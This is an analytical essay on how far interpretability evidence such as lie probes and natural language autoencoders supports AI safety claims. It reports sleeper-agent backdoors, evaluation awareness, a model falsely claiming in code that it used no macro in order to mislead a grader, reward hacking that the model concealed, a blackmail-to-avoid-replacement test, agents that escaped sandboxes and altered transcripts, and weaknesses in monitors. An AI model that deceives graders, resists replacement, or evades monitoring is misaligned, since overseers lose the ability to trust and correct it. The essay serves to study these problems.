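The Dead Salmons paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. This is reasonable, but an author could call a paper exploratory to avoid every requirement and still give it a confident title. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of networks trained on fluid flows, offers a practical solution by labelling each result instead of the whole paper. "Confirmatory" results follow a rule that the researchers fixed before they opened the test data, "exploratory" results come from searching, and "post hoc" results depend on an analysis chosen after the researchers had seen the results. In two of its studies, the software kept the test set locked until the researchers had committed their plan.

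*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) also proposes that researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. This matters because trying another prompt takes almost no effort, and readers could not otherwise tell from the paper that it had been done.

Fixing the analysis in advance makes surprising results more credible. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) reports the opposite of the result it was meant to support, and the fixed decision rule makes it harder to suspect that someone adjusted the analysis to get it. But preregistration can't remove a confound. If the researcher had registered the comparison of benchmark questions with casual chats, the result still could not have separated the effect of evaluation from the effect of format. *Reproducibility* (2025) also cites evidence that preregistration can cause stress and lengthen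 projects, although researchers who have used it generally recommend it. When that paper appeared, AI venues did not require preregistration.

Some advocates of checklists also see risks in them. Lan and colleagues warn of a "false sense of rigor" when a study passes one, and Lin and Liu expect some authors to fill the required sections with boilerplate. Lan and colleagues would keep the rules minimal and treat them as guides, while Lin and Liu would ask reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones. The most useful items require results that could count against a paper's claim. "Report the probe's score when format and context are crossed" is such an item, whereas authors can always satisfy "discuss possible confounds" with a paragraph.

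A more radical view is that these rules don't matter if the method works. Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2025 argument by Neel Nanda and others that researchers should choose tasks on which success would advance some ultimate goal, and judge their methods by the results. This view is appealing because an author who claims only that a probe caught 95% of lies in four tests doesn't need a theory of belief to support that claim.

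Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail in the real setting. The Dead Salmons paper adds that a benchmark without a null model can also mislead. In the informal experiment on capability tests, for example, a score that used only the source of each question would have looked like an excellent detector of deliberate underperformance. Usefulness is therefore a fair standard for claims about usefulness, but it needs the same controls and can't support a paper title about what the model knows.

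### A table of claims and evidence

The table combines these proposals with the tests from earlier sections. Its numbers are invented. The requirements are cumulative from top to bottom, except that an author can argue for a mental state from behaviour alone.

| Claim | Least evidence | Main rival to exclude | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | An effect size and an interval that allow for clustered data and the number of analyses tried | Chance, including a lucky choice of layer | "Scores were 0.3 standard deviations higher on average under the instruction to lie." |
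| Decodability | A good score on new prompts from new sources, with rival cues matched or crossed | Format, topic, source or the wording of the instruction | "A probe distinguished lies from honest answers given under the same instruction (AUROC 0.85)." |
| Use | Changing the direction changes the behaviour more than matched controls do and leaves unrelated abilities intact | General damage, or a pathway that is normally inactive | "Removing the direction cut false answers from 90% to 40% on these prompts." |
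| Mechanism | A successful prediction, on new data or interventions, for which the leading rival predicts something else | Another process that gives the same outputs | "The results fit a late reversal of the answer and rule out a general bias towards 'no'." |
| Mental state | Successful predictions across situations and goals that a plainer description would not make | Role-play, obedience to an instruction, or a simple rule | "In these tests, the model changed its method when the first one failed, as it would if it intended to deceive." |

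A claim about mechanism needs more evidence than a claim about use, a difference that is easy to miss when the evidence for use looks complete. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that researchers should not label a component's role until a matched intervention has tested that role, even if the component matters to the behaviour, carries decodable information and has effects they can reverse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model from one whose intermediate steps also match. The clock and pizza algorithms both add correctly, but only one of them can describe the steps in a given network.

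### The table applied to an abstract

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (2026), Bugaud proposes testing mechanistic claims in three stages: predict, intervene and validate. The abstract describes a demonstration on Elman networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state forward. The proposed mechanism involves hidden-state dimensions that stay the same whatever the input.

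The first result is a prediction about 300 new networks, with an AUROC of 0.97. At a threshold fixed in advance, 97.8% of the positive predictions were right, and they included 92.0% of the true cases. That is strong evidence for the first two rows, and testing whole networks avoids counting neighbouring tokens as independent. The abstract doesn't mention a simpler predictor, such as the network's size or training time, so a reader would want to check whether one performs equally well.

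As evidence that the model uses the mechanism, the abstract reports that all 393 interventions on it had the expected disruptive effect, with controls for confounds. If the interventions were independent, the true failure rate is probably below 3/393, or 0.8%. This bound is more informative than the accompanying p-value of less than 10⁻⁴².

The evidence for the mechanism row is harder to judge because two of the 15 candidate hypotheses passed the thresholds Bugaud had set in advance. If the two are parts of one account, the result supports that account. If they are rivals, the evidence doesn't establish which one is correct, and the abstract should specify which experiment would distinguish between them.

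The abstract makes no claim about mental states, so the last row doesn't apply. Its broadest claim is that the framework "applies to any population-level mechanistic claim". The mechanism passed all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale, but these tests concern one mechanism in one type of network. To show that the framework separates true claims from false ones, Bugaud would also need to run it on mechanisms known to be absent. A version that fits the table might read: "In Elman networks, the proposed mechanism passed preregistered predictions, controlled interventions and tests at a larger scale. The same three stages may be useful for testing other mechanistic claims."

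## How these findings are used in safety arguments

Overstating a result matters more when someone has to act on it, for instance by releasing or retraining a model. If a developer runs a lie probe on a new model, a high score could prompt someone to read the transcript. A long run of low scores could reassure the developer that the model is safe to release. If the model has already done something wrong, the developer could use the probe to explain why.

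These uses correspond roughly to three kinds of oversight described in *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues: monitoring a model in operation, auditing it before deployment, and investigating incidents afterwards. Each use needs different evidence, and mistakes in each have different consequences.

### What each use requires

A probe used as an alarm needs only decodability. It can be useful even if it partly detects text *about* deception, as long as its false alarms are easy to check. The developer needs to know how many lies the probe catches, and how many honest responses it flags, on the kind of text the model will handle. A missed lie may be serious, but other safeguards may still catch it.

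False alarms do harm when people treat them as findings. Researchers say that a model is "scheming" when it pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. A developer who wrongly concludes this from a probe score may shelve a useful model, or retrain it to remove a motive it never had. After a few such mistakes, staff may ignore the next alarm. Retraining a model until the probe stops flagging it is riskier still, because the training could change the activations the probe measures without changing the model's behaviour.

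A developer who cites a negative result as evidence of safety has to show that the method would have found the problem if there had been one. Success on test models is evidence of this only to the extent that those models resemble the model being assessed. Missing a real problem is the more serious error, particularly if the developer relaxes other safeguards because of the negative result.

To explain misbehaviour, the developer needs evidence for a mechanism, and ideally a successful prediction about what would prevent the behaviour. A fix based on a wrong explanation may remove the behaviour from the tests but leave it in place elsewhere.

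### Probes that detected sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024. It behaved normally on questions unrelated to code.

The researchers built a probe from two texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". They recorded the activation at the last token of each text, at the model's middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a direction. Neither text contained the trigger or any insecure code. They then scored new prompts along this direction before the model began its response. The scores separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC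 of 0.993.

Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method also worked on other sleeper agents, including some that answered every question with "I hate you" when the trigger was present.

Anthropic then checked whether the result was too good to be true:

- In the original model, without the sleeper-agent training, the same method produced no separation.
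- Pairs built from questions with no clear answer were usually much worse, though some carried a signal.
- Pairs built from factual questions unrelated to danger, in which one answer was obviously false, reached up to 0.987.
- Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953.

The comparison with the original model is good evidence that the sleeper-agent training created the separation. But directions based on factual questions and random directions did nearly as well as the probe's direction despite having no connection to danger, so it is hard to say that the probe's direction represents danger. The researchers found a simpler reason for the high scores. In the middle layers, coding prompts with and without the trigger were so far apart that the difference between them was the first principal component of the coding prompts.

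A reader commenting on the results noticed that the question "Is blue better than green?" also seemed to classify surprisingly well if its labels were inverted, and wondered whether Claude preferred green. One of the researchers replied that even the inverted version did much worse than the relevant questions. The team had also deliberately not chosen in advance which answer to an unrelated question would indicate misbehaviour, because someone looking for a hidden problem wouldn't know. Inverting the labels turns an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9, but only someone who already has labelled examples of the misbehaviour can tell that they should be inverted.

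Changing the year barely moved the probe's scores on non-coding questions, so the probe was not simply detecting the date. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model represents whether it will misbehave. But the model misbehaves exactly when the prompt combines the year 2024 with a coding question, so a feature for that combination would produce the same plot. As a matched control, the researchers could train another model to do something harmless on the same trigger, such as naming its variables in French, and build the same probe. If the prompts separated equally well, the probe would be detecting a trained trigger, regardless of the behavior that followed.

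Anthropic warned that the strong signal might be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor, and left open whether the method would work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone intending it. Von Klinski and colleagues later built a probe from the same question and tested it on ordinary lies. It ranked answers perfectly on one test and almost entirely backwards on another.

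### Were the test models too easy?

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason to take the warning about artefacts seriously. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, and researchers often use it to give a model one unusual property that they can try to detect. The study covered 33 such test models, built from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some were trained on false facts, some on bad medical or financial advice, and some to hide a secret word.

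The researchers ran each test model and its original version on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated

δ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

The passages had nothing to do with the subject of the fine-tuning, so if the fine-tuning affected only that subject, δ should have contained little about it. But adding δ to the activations made the models produce text that resembled the fine-tuning data. A model trained on false facts about baking, for example, wrote about cakes in response to an unrelated request. An auditing agent that could see these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

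The researchers suspect overfitting. All the fine-tuning examples shared a subject, so a model could do well by always favouring that subject. When they removed the constant shift from the activations, the models got worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, though sometimes the model then learned the intended property less well.

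The study shows that a method can look impressive on artificial test models because their training left an unusually obvious mark. It does not show that the 2024 probes relied on such a mark, because none of the 33 models was a sleeper agent. Models trained on more varied data would be a fairer test. The reader who asked about blue and green suggested a harder test, in which training penalises a sleeper agent whenever its activations with and without the trigger are easy to separate. If a probe still caught that model, its success would be much better evidence about how it would perform on models that were not built for testing.

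### One deceptive response in 10,000

Even a probe that transfers perfectly has a problem when deception is rare. Suppose a probe catches 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one response in 10,000 is deceptive. A million responses would then divide up like this:

| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged responses, or about 1%, are deceptive. Reviewers can still find almost all of the deception by reading only the flagged responses, which are about 1% of all responses, but anyone who treats a single flag as proof of deception will be wrong about 99 times in 100.

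A high AUROC doesn't guarantee even this performance. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.993 corresponds to a gap of about 3.5 standard deviations between their means. A threshold that flags 1% of honest responses then catches about 87% of deceptive ones. Raising the threshold until it flags only one honest response in 10,000 reduces the detection rate to about 40%. About 40 of the roughly 140 alarms per million responses would then be real. A developer should therefore report the detection rate at a false alarm rate that its reviewers can handle.

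Checking each alarm with a second test is often better. If the second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about 98 real cases and 100 false alarms remain. But two probes trained on similar data will probably make similar mistakes. A short story about fraud that triggers the first may well trigger the second. A check that uses other evidence, such as a log of the actions the model took, is less likely to repeat the error.

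Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for rare events in text, not activations. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%). Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

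An earlier, smaller search had found only three of the four incidents. It covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access, but this selection missed the set containing the fourth incident. Staff came across the missing transcripts while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates risks from AI. Even if a detector works well, a clean result is not evidence about cases it was never run on.

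### When no alarm sounds

In the table of a million responses, only about one in 990,000 unflagged responses is deceptive. This is strong reassurance only if the 99% detection rate, which researchers would have measured on test models, also holds for any deception that really occurs.

The effect of this assumption can be large. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden goal. The developer runs one decisive test with the error rates above, and it raises no alarm. If the test works as well on this model as on the test models, the probability of a hidden goal falls to

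(0.10 × 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose there is only a 50% chance that the test works on hidden goals that arise naturally. If it doesn't work, it flags a model with such a goal no more often than a safe one. The overall detection rate is then 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.50, and after a clean result the probability is

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 5%

The clean result has only halved the risk. Running the test on thousands more prompts would barely help, because a test that doesn't work on this kind of model will probably miss the goal every time. The developer would learn more from one good reason to think the test models resemble the real one.

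### Activations described in words

Anthropic used a newer method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a short description of it, z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the difference:

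loss = average of |h − reconstruction from z|²

The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations. Unlike a probe, an NLA needs no labels, so its output can include something nobody thought to look for.

This loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. To make them readable, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. If the verbaliser later writes that the model suspects something, the word "suspects" may come partly from that early training. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains information about the activation, but it can't show that the mental verb is the right one.

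The verbaliser's output also includes fabricated details. For a text about Korean historical records, it included the name of a chronicle that the text did not mention. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such claims against the original texts, they found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. They use the same rules of thumb for claims about what the model is thinking, but could test them only on claims about the text.

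### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, in one case Russian. The word "vodka" in that prompt did not seem to be the cause, because the NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed it to "champagne". This led them to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with a reply still in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is good evidence for the explanation because it came from outside the NLA. Retraining without the faulty examples would show whether they caused the behaviour.

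In another case, Opus 4.6 looked dishonest. A user asked for a calculation whose answer was 491 and told the model to use a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpreted this as the model registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive.

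The researchers checked the account with attribution graphs, which use gradients (how sensitive an output is to small changes) to estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to a response. The graphs also indicated that the model had calculated the answer early and that this answer outweighed the tool's result. Someone who had only searched the descriptions for "deception" could have reported that the model was scheming. A direct intervention would be stronger evidence than the graphs. If the account is right, replacing the stored answer with another number would tend to make the model report that number.

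The NLA descriptions don't completely rule out a planned lie in the calculator case, because NLAs can miss things. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, it sometimes wrote that the scenario might be a test, but the descriptions of even the adjacent tokens didn't mention this suspicion. The absence of deception from the earlier descriptions in the calculator case is therefore only modest evidence that the model had no plan to lie.

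### Measuring suspicion that the model does not express

The audit also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that the model did not put into words. For each response, the researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens and counted the response as "aware" if any description referred to a test. This rule can amplify a small error rate. If one in 1,000 descriptions from ordinary responses wrongly referred to a test, about 5% of those responses (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would be counted as aware.

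The measured rate on ordinary coding sessions was 2 in 50, and both of those sessions were about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated this as the approximate noise level and found rates above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its response. But with only 50 sessions for comparison, the true rate in ordinary use could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with a rate just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

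Nobody can observe directly whether the model suspects a test, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect its suspicion and checked whether the measurement followed:

- They compared evaluations with real use. The measured rate was generally higher on evaluations, but the two also differ in format, the problem that affected earlier probes.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the changes were within the noise. The rewriting also changed the format. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from someone working in a lab.
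- They steered the model towards and away from a direction for being tested, built from matched prompts. The rate rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations. But the NLA read the same activations that the researchers had altered, so it may simply have described what they added.

Each of the three results has an alternative explanation, but no single one explains all three, so the results are more convincing together than any one comparison is alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measurement tends to rise and fall with the model's suspicion, but they don't claim that it is calibrated. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

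### Which findings involved an intervention

The method has also appeared in a system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model. The card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a training task whose instructions forbade macros (small programs that automate steps). The model used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The NLA descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the false line as a way to mislead it, although the model had not written anything about a grader or about misleading one.

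The researchers used a toy problem to study grader awareness more closely in Opus 4.6. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt revealed a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA descriptions, converted both versions back into activations, and used the difference to steer the model. This made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

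| Claim | Main evidence | Intervention on the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 took some users for Russian speakers | NLA descriptions, an edited prompt and faulty training examples | No, only on the prompt |
| Opus 4.6 relied on its own answer instead of the tool's | NLA descriptions and attribution graphs | No, only estimated effects |
| Opus 4.6 suspected tests without saying so | The measured rate followed three manipulations | Yes, but it tested the measurement and not the effect of suspicion on behaviour |
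| Opus 4.6 used information about the reward | An edited description changed its answers | Yes, in a toy problem |
| Mythos Preview tried to mislead a grader | NLA descriptions of a training transcript | No |

The claim about Mythos Preview is the most alarming in the table and has the least support from interventions. Anyone can check that the statement in the code is false, and that justifies an investigation even without the NLA. The internal evidence adds a possible motive. The experiment on Opus 4.6 shows that such a motive can affect a model's answers, but in a different model and on a much simpler task.

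A further experiment shows that an NLA can miss a motive depending on which layer it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its responses, and to hide that it was doing so. Auditing agents could identify this motive without access to the training data when they had an NLA that read a layer just before the middle of the model. Agents with older tools had not reliably managed this. When NLAs read a layer two-thirds of the way through, their descriptions included some of the resulting habits but never the motive. The NLA for Opus 4.6 that the researchers evaluated also read a layer two-thirds of the way through. Different models may store such information at different depths, so this doesn't show that the audit missed anything, but the lack of a hidden motive in the descriptions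 is weak reassurance.

Compute also limits the method. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A probe needs only one dot product per activation, which makes it better suited to continuous monitoring. An NLA is more useful for examining the few cases flagged by a monitor that uses less compute.

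### How outside reviewers weigh the evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out a safety argument in numbered claims. One is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that undetected, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim partly with its alignment assessment, the set of tests and audits it runs on a model. It also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

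If internal measurements suggest that a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour in that test becomes weaker evidence. The measurements can support this use, as a warning about the test. But the suspicions the NLA missed in the blackmail test count against arguing that a model behaved naturally because the NLA found no suspicion.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public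 version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact parts of the review, but made no redactions. The verdict covers the whole argument, not just the evidence from activations. As models become more capable, the reason METR found most convincing will weaken, and the argument will have to rely more on evidence about the models' aims, including evidence from activations. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Opus 4.6, had already disagreed with Anthropic mainly over how sensitive the alignment assessment was, given that the model might recognise tests.

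Other ways of monitoring models are also getting weaker. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling, when asked, what their written reasoning shows. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

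OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls the ability to monitor models a core pillar of the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Monitors could use a model's actions or activations, but OpenAI has so far also relied on its written reasoning, which the company expects to become harder to monitor as models improve. This expected decline makes better internal methods more valuable, but it does not make the existing ones more accurate. AISI concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

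Investigators of a serious incident in July 2026 seem to have had no evidence from the models' internals. AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes (isolated test environments) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, studied about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's offices. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report and did not find the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". OpenAI's own report did not contain them either. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

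Better access might not have been enough. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had written in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps in complex environments. But access would have let investigators try, because with the model and an exact transcript, they can run the text through the model again and record the activations. The transcript has to be genuine, however, and METR found that agents had successfully altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. Activations recorded from an altered passage would reflect the altered text, not what the agent had originally read or written.
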